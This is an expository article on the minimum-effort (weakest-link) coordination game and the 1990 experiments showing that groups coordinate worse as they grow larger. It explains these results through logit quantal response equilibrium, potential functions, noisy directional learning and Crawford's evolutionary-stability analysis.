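# Why coordination gets harder in larger groups: quantal response and noisy-choice explanations

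## The minimum-effort game and the effect of group size

The minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game, is a model of joint work in which everyone's reward depends on whoever does the least. Each member of a group chooses a level of effort without knowing what the others will choose. Members bear the cost of their own effort, but all receive the same benefit, which rises only when the lowest effort in the group rises. The game entered economics in the 1980s, when John Bryant proposed games of this kind as a model of an economy stuck in a slump, where every producer would do more if the others did too.

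The minimum-effort game owes much of its fame to laboratory experiments. In standard game theory, neither the number of players nor the cost of effort changes the game's equilibria, as long as players gain when everyone raises their effort together. Yet van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, found that groups of about fifteen students sank to the lowest effort within a few rounds, while pairs who stayed together mostly climbed to the highest. Two later explanations start from imperfect choice. Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt built random errors into the definition of equilibrium. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, studied how players who are unsure of one another adjust from round to round.

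### Payoffs and equilibria

Take a group of n players. Each one receives

payoff = a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort) + a constant

The number a is what each player gains when the lowest effort rises by one unit, and b is what a unit of one's own effort costs. The constant keeps payoffs from being negative. The ratio c = b/a, called the effort cost, is what matters for behaviour. If a unit of joint effort brings each player 20 cents and a unit of own effort costs 10 cents, then c = 1/2. The games of interest have c between 0 and 1, because effort is free when c = 0, and when c is above 1 nobody would want to work even if all the others did.

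The story behind the game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in 1755 described hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a smaller animal alone. In Crawford's version, each hunter decides how to divide his effort between the stag and rabbits. The least committed hunter determines the chance of catching the stag, because it escapes through the weakest point in the ring of hunters. The value of the stag corresponds to a, and the rabbits that a hunter passes up correspond to b. A modern equivalent is a team whose members share the output equally and whose slowest member limits that output, so any effort the others make beyond his level is wasted.

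The numbers from the 1990 experiment make the incentives concrete. Efforts ran from 1 to 7 in whole steps, with a = $0.20, b = $0.10 and a constant of $0.60. These are some of the payoffs per round:

| Own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

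Suppose everybody chooses 4, so that each player earns $1.00. A player who alone switches to 5 pays 10 cents for the extra unit of effort, but the lowest effort stays at 4, so the payoff drops to $0.90. A player who alone switches to 3 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents of benefit because the lowest effort falls to 3, so the payoff is again $0.90. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone, so "everybody chooses 4" is a Nash equilibrium.

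The same reasoning works at every other common effort. A player can lower the minimum alone but cannot raise it alone. Raising effort by a unit therefore costs b and brings nothing, while lowering it by a unit saves b but loses a, which leaves the player worse off whenever c is below 1. This holds with one partner or with fifteen, and at c = 0.1 as well as at c = 0.9. In all these cases, the experimental game has seven equilibria in which each player picks a definite effort, one for each effort level.

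All players also rank the seven equilibria in the same order, so economists call the equilibria Pareto-ranked. Each step up in the common effort adds a − b, here 10 cents, to everyone's payoff, from $0.70 when all choose 1 to $1.30 when all choose 7. In the prisoner's dilemma, the better-known model of failed cooperation, each player gains by deserting the outcome that is best for the group. In this game, by contrast, a player who drops from 7 to 1 while all the others stay at 7 cuts his own payoff from $1.30 to $0.70 and leaves the others with $0.10 each. Ordinary greed therefore does not explain why players might all end up choosing 1.

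### What standard theory has to offer

Many games have more than one Nash equilibrium, and game theorists have devised extra tests, known as refinements, to weed out the implausible ones. One well-known refinement, trembling-hand perfection, keeps only equilibria that players would stick to if each of them had a tiny chance of making a mistake. All seven equilibria pass this test because each is strict, meaning that a player who deviates earns less, by at least 10 cents in the example. A small enough chance of error by the others therefore cannot make deviating attractive. As Crawford points out, all seven also pass two more demanding tests, properness and strategic stability. These refinements check whether a player would keep to an equilibrium that everybody already expects, so they don't help players who don't yet know which one to expect.

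John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten went further in 1988 with a general theory of equilibrium selection, meant to single out one equilibrium in every game. Their theory gives first priority to payoff dominance, the principle that players will settle on an equilibrium that is better for all of them than any other, which in the minimum-effort game is the one with the highest effort. The principle is easy to grasp without training, and Crawford grants that it is the obviously correct way to coordinate. But it depends only on the payoffs players get when everyone chooses the same effort, and those don't vary with n. Payoff dominance therefore selects effort 7 for groups of two, sixteen or a thousand. Raising the effort cost c doesn't change the selection either, as long as c stays below 1.

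Harsanyi and Selten had a second criterion, risk dominance, which does respond to cost. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, illustrate it with the smallest possible minimum-effort game, in which two players choose between efforts 1 and 2. Set a = 1, so that b = c, and leave out the constant. A player's own payoffs are then:

| Own effort | Partner chooses 1 | Partner chooses 2 |
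|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| 2 | 1 − 2c | 2 − 2c |

When both players choose 1, a player who switches to 2 loses c. When both choose 2, a player who switches to 1 loses 1 − c. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by switching by mistake, which is the low-effort equilibrium if c is above 1/2 and the high-effort equilibrium if c is below 1/2. The same threshold applies to a player who has no idea what the partner will do and gives each choice a probability of one half. Effort 2 then has an expected payoff of 1.5 − 2c and effort 1 gives 1 − c for certain, so effort 2 is better exactly when c is below 1/2.

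Risk dominance fits common sense better than payoff dominance does, since people ought to be warier of a joint venture when it costs them more to join. But Goeree and Holt note that theorists have not agreed on how to extend it to games with more players or more choices, so it gives no settled answer for a group of sixteen. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also happened to set c at 1/2, where neither of two neighbouring efforts risk-dominates the other, even with only two players.

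### Strategic uncertainty

The refinements and payoff dominance leave out doubt about the other players. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues define strategic uncertainty as uncertainty about the purposeful behaviour of others. It can remain even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. The usual equilibrium concepts assume it away. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to what the others actually do, as if everyone had guessed right. Bruttel and colleagues report that many people in the laboratory give up some expected payoff to avoid this uncertainty.

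Dislike isn't needed to explain caution in the minimum-effort game, though. Consider a player who cares only about average earnings and is deciding whether to add one more unit of effort. The unit costs b for certain. It brings a only if every other player is already at that level or above. So it is worth adding only if

probability that all the others reach that level > b/a = c

A player in a group of n depends on n − 1 others, compared with just one in a pair. If each of the others independently reaches the level with probability p, they all reach it with probability pⁿ⁻¹, so the condition becomes pⁿ⁻¹ > c.

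At c = 1/2, someone in a pair should choose the highest effort if the partner is more likely than not to choose it. In a group of sixteen, the probability p that each other player chooses it must be above 95 per cent. If p is only 90 per cent, the chance that all fifteen others choose the highest effort is about 21 per cent. The required probability also rises with the cost of effort. At c = 0.9 it is 90 per cent in a pair and about 99.3 per cent in a group of sixteen.

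None of this alters the equilibria. If everyone is certain that everyone else will choose 7, then p is 1 and the condition holds at any group size. The trembling-hand test is easy to pass because it lets the chance of a mistake shrink towards zero. But in a group of sixteen with c = 1/2, a constant error rate of 5 per cent per person is enough to make the top effort a bad choice.

In Crawford's account of the same problem, a player will choose the highest effort only if she thinks it likely that all the others find that choice obvious and that they all expect everyone else to find it obvious too. He observes that most people regard the highest effort as a good bet in a small group but a poor one in a large group. These beliefs are self-confirming, because players who expect a large group to fail choose lower effort, which makes the group fail.

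### The experiment of 1990

The subjects of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil were undergraduates at Texas A&M University. They played the game repeatedly for money and could not communicate before or during play. According to Crawford, a subject could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session, which were substantial stakes for students at the time. In a single ten-round treatment with the payoffs above, each subject would have earned $13.00 if the whole group always chose 7, and $7.00 if it always chose 1.

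In all but a few treatments, the experimenters announced only the lowest effort in the group after each round, so a player who saw a minimum of 2 could not tell whether one person had chosen it or ten. In the other treatments they announced everybody's effort, which seems to have made little difference. Devetag and Ortmann write instead in *When and Why?*, a survey of experiments on coordination failure, that subjects learned only their own payoffs. The two accounts are nearly equivalent, because a player who knows their own effort and payoff can work out the minimum.

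The experimenters varied the cost of effort and the size of the group. In treatment A, all 14 to 16 people in a session played the basic game as one group. In treatment B, the same people continued with b set to zero, so that effort was free. Treatment A′ restored the original payoffs. Treatment C kept those payoffs but split the session into pairs (and in one case a group of three). Some subjects had a new partner every round, and others kept the same partner throughout. Some sessions ended early, after A or A′.

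| Treatment | Group | Effort cost c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 to 16 | 1/2 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| B | 14 to 16 | 0 | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| A′ | 14 to 16 | 1/2 | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| C, changing partners | 2 | 1/2 | efforts drifted, with no clear trend |
| C, fixed partners | 2 | 1/2 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |

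In treatment A, players' first choices were spread widely over the seven effort levels. Choices then fell quickly, and by the tenth round the lowest effort was the most common choice in every session, which put play close to the equilibrium that every player ranked last.

Treatment B makes it unlikely that the students chose low efforts because they misunderstood the game. When effort was free, the same students, reading the same kind of payoff table, mostly chose the highest level: 84 per cent did so in the first round, and almost everyone did by the fifth. Perhaps the most striking result in the paper is that efforts collapsed again, faster than the first time, when the 10-cent cost returned. The group had just seen itself coordinate at the highest level, which should have given the students an excellent reason to expect the same again.

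However, Treatment B is weaker evidence about effort cost in general. When effort is free, players can't lose by choosing 7, whatever the others do, so standard theory also gives a reason to expect high effort. The contrast between A and B therefore shows that the players responded to the risk of wasted effort, but it doesn't show that a cost of 3/4 leads to worse results than a cost of 1/4, a difference that common sense predicts but standard theory doesn't. Later experiments, including Goeree and Holt's, varied the cost within that range.

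The evidence on group size is better, but the most quoted comparison, 90 per cent choosing the highest effort in fixed pairs against 72 per cent choosing the lowest in large groups, combines two differences. Fixed pairs are smaller than groups of fifteen, and they also let each player influence what the partner does later. A player who keeps choosing 7 for a few rounds, at some expense, can teach a hesitant partner that 7 is safe. In a large group the others can't see that choice, because the announced minimum stays where it was. Crawford thinks fixed pairs were the only minimum-effort treatment in which this kind of long-run strategy probably mattered.

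Changing partners every round removes most of that motive, and effort in the pairs then neither collapsed nor climbed. Devetag and Ortmann distinguish two meanings of "coordination failure", which are failing to settle on any equilibrium and settling on one that is worse than another available one. The large groups failed mostly in the second way, while the changing pairs seem closer to the first. Small and large groups therefore still behaved differently under the same payoffs, and this difference is harder to explain away than the result for fixed pairs. The order of play does not obviously explain it either, because the subjects played in pairs right after the collapse in A′, and any lasting effect of that experience would probably have made them more pessimistic.

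The choice of parameters limits what we can conclude from the pairs' drifting. Goeree and Holt call the parameters of the large-group treatments rather extreme. In the logit explanation they helped develop, the direction in which efforts tend depends on whether the product of group size and effort cost is above or below 1. This product was about seven in treatments A and A′, zero in treatment B, and exactly 1 in the pairs. The pairs may therefore have drifted because the experimenters had unintentionally chosen the one value at which the theory predicts no tendency in either direction. Pairs with a much lower or much higher effort cost might have behaved quite differently.

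Devetag and Ortmann list several later teams that replicated the collapse in larger groups, using the same payoff table with between 6 and 14 subjects. They are sceptical that coordination failure is common in general, inside the laboratory or outside it, and think that economists read too much into the early experiments. They do not dispute the result in the basic game, but they doubt how far it carries over to other payoffs, longer play and richer communication.

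A group of sixteen has the same seven equilibria as a pair, in the same order of preference, but behaves very differently. The condition pⁿ⁻¹ > c only partly explains why. It gives the confidence each player needs, which rises with both the size of the group and the cost of effort, but it takes p as given. The rules of the game don't determine whether p is 90, 99 or 100 per cent, and if it were 100 the size of the group would not matter. To explain why n and c matter when the equilibria do not change, we need to know where the players' doubt about one another comes from and how large it is.

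## The logit-equilibrium explanation of Anderson, Goeree and Holt

Players may doubt one another simply because people make mistakes. If everyone in a group means to choose the highest effort but independently slips to something lower 5 per cent of the time, the chance that all the others hold to it shrinks as the group grows:

| Group size n | Chance that all the others choose the highest effort |
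|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.49 |

At c = 1/2, this chance must be above one half. It is 0.51 in a group of 14 but falls below one half in a group of 15, even though members of the larger group are no more careless than members of the pair.

It is odd to hold the error rate constant at 5 per cent, though, because people presumably take more care when they would lose more by making a mistake. In this game, that loss depends on what the others do. A player who chooses low effort loses a lot if everyone else is sure to choose high effort, but little if someone else will probably choose low effort by mistake anyway. Anderson, Goeree and Holt therefore let the error rate depend on the size of the loss, which in turn depends on everyone's error rate.

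### Quantal response

The idea of choice with errors comes from psychology. Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s modelled experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The subjects were nearly always right when the difference was large, but their answers were partly random when it was small. Economists replace brightness or loudness with expected payoff. They call behaviour quantal response when people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

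Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of each option proportional to its payoff, so that someone facing payoffs of 2 and 1 picks the better option two times in three. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out two drawbacks. The rule breaks down when payoffs can be negative, and adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions. The $0.60 constant in the 1990 experiment, for example, would make players look more careless. The logit rule avoids both problems by using exponentials:

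probability of option 1 = exp(π₁/μ) / [exp(π₁/μ) + exp(π₂/μ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(π₁ − π₂)/μ)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the expected payoffs of the two options, and μ is the noise parameter, which sets the size of the errors. (Goeree and his co-authors use λ, which is 1/μ.) Only the difference between the payoffs matters. When the payoffs are equal, each option has a probability of one half, and each increase of μ in the difference multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by about 2.7. With μ = 0.2, a player chooses the better option 73 per cent of the time when its advantage is 0.2, 95 per cent when it is 0.6 and 99.3 per cent when it is 1. Players almost always choose the better option when μ is close to 0, and choose almost at random when μ is very large.

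The logit rule follows if people compare payoffs that include random disturbances, which are independent and have a particular bell-like distribution. A disturbance can be a miscalculation or a sensible private taste that the experimenter doesn't know about, and the mathematics is the same either way. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, also mention curiosity, boredom and inertia as sources of noise. To support the assumption that larger stakes reduce noise, they cite an experiment by John List and Todd Cherry on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Refusing a low offer costs the player money, and players did it less often when the sum rose from $20 to $400.

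In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey turned quantal response into an equilibrium concept for games. In their quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to expected payoffs, which are calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities. With the logit rule, the result is a logit equilibrium. Players have correct beliefs about how often others make each choice, as in a Nash equilibrium, but they don't always choose a best response. As the noise parameter μ goes to zero, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

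### How errors multiply

The smallest minimum-effort game shows what happens when beliefs and errors have to agree. Each of n players chooses low or high effort, one unit apart, with a = 1. If every player chooses high effort with probability p, it brings pⁿ⁻¹ − c more than low effort, which is the difference behind the earlier condition pⁿ⁻¹ > c. Putting this gain into the logit rule gives

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(pⁿ⁻¹ − c)/μ)]

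The p on the right is what players expect of each other, and the p on the left is what they do in response. An equilibrium is a value of p at which the two are equal.

If c = 1/4, μ = 0.2 and two players are each certain that the other will choose high effort, the gain from high effort is 0.75. Under the logit rule, each then chooses it 97.7 per cent of the time, so their certainty is slightly too strong. Once each player allows for the other's errors, the gain drops to about 0.73 and the probability to 97.4 per cent, and further corrections change almost nothing.

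A group of five also starts at 97.7 per cent, because the gain is still 0.75 if all the others are certain to choose high effort. But if each of the four others chooses high effort 97.7 per cent of the time, all four do so only 91 per cent of the time, and the response falls to 96.5 per cent. At that rate all four choose high effort 87 per cent of the time, and the response falls to 95.6 per cent. Each player's probability of choosing high effort is 91 per cent after ten rounds of this reasoning and 85 per cent after thirteen. It then falls sharply, to 26 per cent after seventeen rounds, and settles at 22.5 per cent.

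Solving the equation for different group sizes gives:

| Group size n | High solution | Dividing point | Low solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.974 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.969 | 0.500 | 0.332 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.823 | 0.234 |
| 5 | none | none | 0.225 |

In the table, the high solution hardly changes between two players and four, then disappears with five. Groups of three and four also have a low solution, and they reach the high one only if their initial expectations are above the dividing point between the two. In a group of three, players must begin by expecting high effort more than half the time for repeated corrections to take them to the high solution. In a group of four, they must expect it more than 82 per cent of the time, so low effort becomes more likely even before the high solution disappears.

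The dividing point also solves the equation, so it is an equilibrium too, but any small departure from it grows. Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, used repeated logit responses as a general test, counting an equilibrium as stable if the responses settle there. They report that in certain games the stable equilibria predicted earlier experimental results better than the full set did. Goeree and colleagues give another reason not to treat the dividing point as a forecast. The point moves down when effort costs less, which, if it were a forecast, would mean that people choose high effort less often when effort costs less. The movement makes sense if the point is a boundary, because a lower boundary makes the high solution easier to reach.

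The feedback has a much larger effect than the errors alone. With a constant error rate of 5 per cent and c = 1/4, high effort would remain the better choice in groups of up to 28. In the group of five, the gain from high effort at that error rate is 0.56, more than twice the cost of the extra unit. High effort still collapses, without anyone being badly wrong at any step, because a gain of 0.56 is slightly too small to keep the error rate at 5 per cent. Players instead err 5.6 per cent of the time, which reduces the gain and so leads to more errors.

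More noise usually makes coordination on high effort harder, but not for every group. When μ is very large, choices are almost random and only one solution remains. It lies above one half if (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than c, because high effort is then the better choice against partners who choose at random. Goeree and his co-authors write that enough noise can leave a pair with c = 0.4 with only a solution below one half. This seems to be a mistake, since for a pair (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ is 0.5, which is greater than 0.4. Their claim does hold for three or more players at c = 0.4.

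In the volunteer's dilemma, the feedback runs the other way. The whole group benefits if at least one member volunteers, but each would rather someone else did it, so the more often others volunteer, the less reason anyone has to do the same. Players' responses therefore partly offset errors. Nash equilibrium predicts that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer at all. With logit errors, that outcome becomes very unlikely in a very large group, because some people will still volunteer. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith, the no-volunteer outcome became steadily rarer as groups grew from 3 to 12. This suggests that noise makes large groups fail in the minimum-effort game because one error is enough to spoil the result and the fear of errors discourages effort, not because noise harms large groups in general.

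### Can a theory of errors be wrong?

In 2008, Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved that quantal response equilibrium in its most general form can fit any behaviour in any game if the modeller is free to choose the errors. The modeller need only assume errors that systematically make one option look better than it is. Goeree and colleagues answer that applied work almost never uses this freedom. Under the standard assumption that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, players can choose high effort more than half the time only if it has the higher expected payoff.

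This restriction rules out many outcomes. In the two-effort game with five players and c = 1/4, high effort has the higher expected payoff only if p is above 0.71. No amount of noise can produce an equilibrium in which players choose high effort 60 per cent of the time, because at that rate low effort is better and most players would choose it. The restriction doesn't depend on the logit formula. It becomes tighter when a researcher has to explain several treatments with a single value of μ, as in most of the tests.

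### A continuous range of efforts

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, analysed the game with a continuous range of efforts, where it is a Nash equilibrium for all players to choose the same effort, whatever its level. The players' choices form a distribution, where F(e) is the probability that a player chooses an effort of e or less, and the density f(e) measures how concentrated choices are around e.

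The expected payoff changes with effort in the same way as before. A small increase at e raises the group minimum only if all n − 1 others have chosen more than e, which has probability (1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹, and it costs c in any case. The slope of the expected payoff is therefore (1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c. Under the logit rule, the density is proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ), so it rises where the expected payoff rises and falls where the expected payoff falls. Differentiating gives

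μ f′(e) = f(e) × [(1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c]

On the left, f′ is the slope of the density. The bracket on the right is the incentive to raise effort slightly. The factor f(e) appears because the incentive determines the percentage change in the density. A higher μ means more noise, which makes the density less responsive to the incentive and the curve flatter. At the lowest effort, F is 0 and the bracket equals 1 − c, which is positive. At the highest effort, F is 1 and the bracket equals −c. The density therefore rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak is where (1 − F)ⁿ⁻¹ = c, which is also the break-even condition for a cautious player deciding whether to trust the rest of the group. With sixteen players and c = 1/2, 95 per cent of choices are above the peak, so the peak must be close to the bottom of the range.

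Adding up both sides of the equation over the whole range gives a simple result. The left side becomes μ times the difference between the density at the top and the density at the bottom. On the right, the substitution u = 1 − F turns the first part into the integral of uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/n, and the second part is just c. So

f(top) − f(bottom) = (1/n − c)/μ

The 1/n is the chance that a given player's effort is the lowest in the group when all n players behave alike. Extra effort helps a player only in that case, so a small increase brings an average of 1/n per unit of effort and costs c per unit. Efforts are denser at the top of the range than at the bottom if nc is below 1, and the reverse if nc is above 1. The noise parameter changes the size of this difference but never which end is denser.

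Suppose players with c = 1/4 and μ = 0.2, the values of the two-effort example, can choose any effort from 0 to 1. Solving the equation numerically gives an average effort of about 0.64 in a pair, 0.54 in a group of three, 0.48 in a group of four and 0.45 in a group of five. The decline is smooth, without the sudden collapse at n = 5, and the average levels off toward 0.40 as the group grows without limit, because players who err this much choose many middling efforts whatever their incentives are. Group size matters more when there is less noise. At μ = 0.05, the average falls from about 0.89 in a pair toward 0.19 as the group grows without limit. The lowest effort in the group, on which everyone's benefit depends, falls further than the average.

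### One equilibrium, and how it responds to cost and group size

In the 2001 paper, Anderson and his co-authors prove that the continuous game has exactly one logit equilibrium, and that it is symmetric, meaning that every player's effort follows the same distribution. At any level of noise, efforts fall when the cost of effort or the number of players rises, in the sense that a player becomes less likely to exceed any given effort level inside the range. By contrast, the Nash equilibria in which everyone chooses the same effort do not change with cost or group size. Goeree and Holt add that there are also Nash equilibria in which players randomise between two efforts, and in these a higher cost makes the higher effort more likely, which is counterintuitive.

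Adding up the logit equation from the bottom of the range only as far as e shows why the symmetric equilibrium is unique:

μ f(e) = μ f(bottom) + [1 − (1 − F(e))ⁿ]/n − cF(e)

Since f is the slope of F, the equation determines that slope at every point once we know f(bottom), the density at the lowest effort. F has to start at 0 and reach exactly 1 at the highest effort. If f(bottom) is too large, F reaches 1 before the highest effort, and if it is too small, F is still below 1 there, so only one value of f(bottom) works.

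The same equation explains the effect of cost. A higher c reduces the slope of F more where F is large than where it is small. Since F must still reach 1 at the maximum effort, it has to rise faster at low efforts and more slowly at high ones. F is then higher than before at every effort between the minimum and maximum, so a larger share of choices lies below any given effort. Adding a player has the same effect because it also reduces the slope more where F is large.

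When the noise μ is very small, F rises steeply except where the right-hand side of the equation is close to zero. If nc is below 1, the right-hand side is close to zero only when F is close to 0. F then stays near 0 across almost the whole range and jumps to 1 at the end, which means that nearly everyone chooses the highest effort. If nc is above 1, the right-hand side is close to zero only when F is close to 1, so F jumps at the start of the range and nearly everyone chooses the lowest effort. If nc is exactly 1, F stays near 0 for the first 1/n of the range and then jumps to near 1. For pairs with c = 1/2, the jump is at the midpoint.

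As the noise shrinks to zero, the model selects one of the infinitely many Nash equilibria, and which one it selects depends on both effort cost (c) and group size (n). Anderson and his co-authors describe this limit as the analogue of the risk-dominant outcome in games with two players and two choices. Many theorists who study noisy evolution go straight to the limit, but Anderson and colleagues decline to do so in their later work because estimates of the noise in laboratory data are clearly above zero. In real groups, efforts therefore change gradually as n and c rise, both below and above the threshold nc = 1, instead of jumping at that point.

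The uniqueness result depends on players choosing effort from a continuous range, since with only two effort levels there can be two stable solutions. In *The Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1999) prove that the symmetric logit equilibrium is also unique in a wider class of games where payoffs depend on how a player ranks among the others, including certain auctions and price wars.

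### The potential

The threshold nc = 1 also follows from a different argument that doesn't assume that players make errors. Some games have a potential, a single function of everyone's choices whose slope in each player's choice equals the slope of that player's own payoff. If any player gains 10 cents by changing effort, the potential also rises by 10 cents, so players who each look only at their own payoff act as if they were all trying to increase the potential.

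For the minimum-effort game, with a = 1, the potential is

V = (lowest effort in the group) − c × (sum of all efforts)

We can check this by raising one player's effort slightly. The first term grows only if that player alone had the lowest effort, and the second falls by c per unit of effort. Both changes match those in the player's own payoff. The other players' costs stay fixed, so they don't affect the slope.

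If everyone chooses the same effort e, the potential is e − nce, or e(1 − nc). It is greatest at the highest effort when nc is below 1 and at the lowest effort when nc is above 1. Goeree and Holt note that for two players, maximizing potential reduces to risk dominance, with the dividing line at c = 1/2. Unlike risk dominance, it applies directly to groups of any size.

V counts the benefit once and the cost n times, even though all n players enjoy the benefit, because it tracks only what each player gains or loses from their own move. Suppose fifteen people with the 1990 payoffs move one at a time from a common effort of 4 to a common effort of 5. The first fourteen movers lose 10 cents each, because the minimum stays at 4 until the last person has moved. The last mover pays 10 cents and gains 20, for a net gain of 10 cents. These changes in the movers' own payoffs add up to a loss of $1.30,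 which is the fall in the potential.

When fifteen players lower their effort one at a time, the first to move loses 10 cents and the other fourteen each save 10 cents, for a total gain of $1.30. With only two players, one player's loss cancels the other's gain, whether they are lowering or raising their effort.

The fifteen people each gain 10 cents from the climb, or $1.50 in total. Most of that gain arises because the last mover's step benefits the other fourteen, and the potential V leaves this benefit out because nobody moves for the sake of others. V therefore measures how well individual incentives support a move from one common effort to another, rather than the group's welfare.

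A high potential does not by itself explain why a group would end up there. Without errors, a group can rest at any common effort, including those with a low potential. Noise is what keeps the players moving. The 2001 paper therefore works with a stochastic potential:

stochastic potential = expected value of V + μ × (sum of the players' entropies)

Entropy, −∫ f ln f, measures how spread out a player's choices are and is greatest when every effort is equally likely. Concentrating the distribution on efforts with a high potential raises the expected value of V but lowers entropy, and μ determines how much that loss counts. The condition for maximizing the expected value of V plus μ times entropy is the logit equation, so the logit equilibrium is the best compromise between potential and randomness. As μ approaches zero, only the potential matters, which explains why the limit depends on nc.

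### How players might get there

No player knows the stochastic potential, let alone tries to maximise it. The 2004 paper supplies a process that would do it for them. Its starting point is an idea from Reinhard Selten and Joachim Buchta, who found in an auction experiment that people tend to shift their decisions in the direction that would have paid better in recent conditions. Anderson and his co-authors assume that each player's effort x keeps changing according to

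change in x = (slope of expected payoff at x) × dt + σ × (random shock)

where dt is a short interval of time. Players drift uphill, faster where the slope is steep, and meanwhile normally distributed shocks of size σ push them up or down. They don't need to know the best choice or to work out what anyone else is thinking. They only need a rough sense of whether a bit more effort would help or hurt.

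A rule of this kind is familiar from physics, where it describes a charged particle in water. An electric field pulls the particle one way while collisions with water molecules jostle it at random. Physicists have long known how the distribution of many such particles evolves, through a formula called the Fokker–Planck equation. For the players' efforts it reads

rate of change of F(e) = −(slope of expected payoff at e) × f(e) + μ f′(e), with μ = σ²/2

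The first term is the drift. Where the payoff rises with effort, players cross e on their way up, and the share of players below e shrinks. The second term is the effect of the random shocks, which spread players from crowded effort levels to less crowded ones and so flatten the distribution. The distribution stops changing when the two terms cancel, which again requires μf′ = f × slope, the logit equation. Here the logit form follows from normal shocks and doesn't have to be assumed. The noise parameter μ is half the variance of the shocks per unit of time.

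It remains to show that the distribution does stop changing. Anderson and colleagues prove that under this process the stochastic potential never falls. Its rate of change is the sum, over all players, of

∫ (rate of change of F)² / f

A square can't be negative, so the stochastic potential keeps rising until every player's distribution stops changing. The expected potential and the entropy are both bounded above, so the stochastic potential can't rise forever, and the process must end in a logit equilibrium. The continuous minimum-effort game has only one. In games with several logit equilibria, which one the players reach depends on where they start.

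The proof assumes that players respond to the whole distribution of efforts in the population. Anderson, Goeree and Holt defend this assumption by citing experiments in which people meet new partners every round and learn what to expect on average. They acknowledge that a group whose members stay together would need a different equation, because its members react to one another's actual choices. The assumption fits the 1990 experiments with changing pairs, but not the large groups whose effort collapsed, because the same people played together throughout and saw their group's minimum after each round. For those groups, the logit equilibrium can describe where play ends up, but the proof doesn't show that play must end up there.

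The size of the shocks also stays constant, so players don't grow more confident with experience. They make as many errors after a hundred rounds as at the start, even after a streak of good results. History has no lasting effect either, so a population in which everyone began at the highest effort would in time show the same spread of efforts as one in which everyone began at the lowest.

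## Crawford's evolutionary and adaptive explanation

In the 1990 experiment, students' first choices were scattered. In most treatments the scatter shrank as each group converged on one effort level, so the students were not making errors at a steady rate. Crawford built his explanation around this convergence. He first used a stability test from biology, which gives roughly the right predictions but for reasons that can't literally apply to students. He then replaced it with a learning model in which players become less uncertain about one another with experience.

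### Evolutionary stability

The biologist John Maynard Smith studied games whose players inherit their behaviour from a parent. Players who earn higher payoffs leave more offspring, so their behaviour spreads. He defined a strategy as evolutionarily stable if members of a population playing it earn strictly more than any mutants who enter in small enough numbers. In a population of N, the smallest possible number of mutants is one, so the test compares a single mutant's payoff with that of the other N − 1 players.

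Natural selection favours a deviator that earns more than the others after the deviation, whereas Nash equilibrium depends on whether the deviator earns more than it would have otherwise. A mutant that harms itself can therefore spread if it harms the others more. Crawford calls this beggar-thy-neighbour selection.

If the whole population plays the minimum-effort game as one group with the 1990 payoffs and everyone chooses 7, each player earns $1.30. A mutant that chooses 6 lowers the group minimum to 6. It then earns $1.20 while the others earn $1.10, because everyone loses the same benefit but only the mutant saves on effort. Its type multiplies until it takes over, and then a mutant that chooses 5 can do the same. No mutant can choose less than the lowest effort, 1, and one that chooses 2 when the others choose 1 earns ten cents less than they do. The lowest effort is therefore the only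 evolutionarily stable strategy.

If the same population forms new random pairs every round, the mutant that chooses 6 still earns $1.20, because its partner always chooses 7. But in a population of sixteen, each of the others meets the mutant only one time in fifteen and earns $1.30 the rest of the time. Their average is about $1.29, so the mutant type dies out.

In general, a mutant that cuts its effort by one unit gives up a − b. Only one of the N − 1 others meets it, and that partner loses a, which makes an average loss of a/(N − 1) for each of them. The mutant does worse than the rest if a − b is greater than a/(N − 1), or

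N > 1 + 1/(1 − c)

At c = 1/2 the right-hand side is 3, so each of the seven efforts is evolutionarily stable in a population of four or more. At c = 0.9 stability requires a population of 12 or more.

These predictions come close to the 1990 results for both the large groups and the changing pairs. Crawford traces the difference between the two cases to a jump in payoffs. When everyone plays in one group, a single low effort cuts everybody's benefit, however large the population. With random pairs, a small share of low efforts changes the average payoff only slightly. He proves that if payoffs change continuously with the shares of the population playing each strategy, every strict Nash equilibrium in which all players choose alike is evolutionarily stable, at least in a large enough population. Selection can therefore favour one such equilibrium over another only where payoffs jump.

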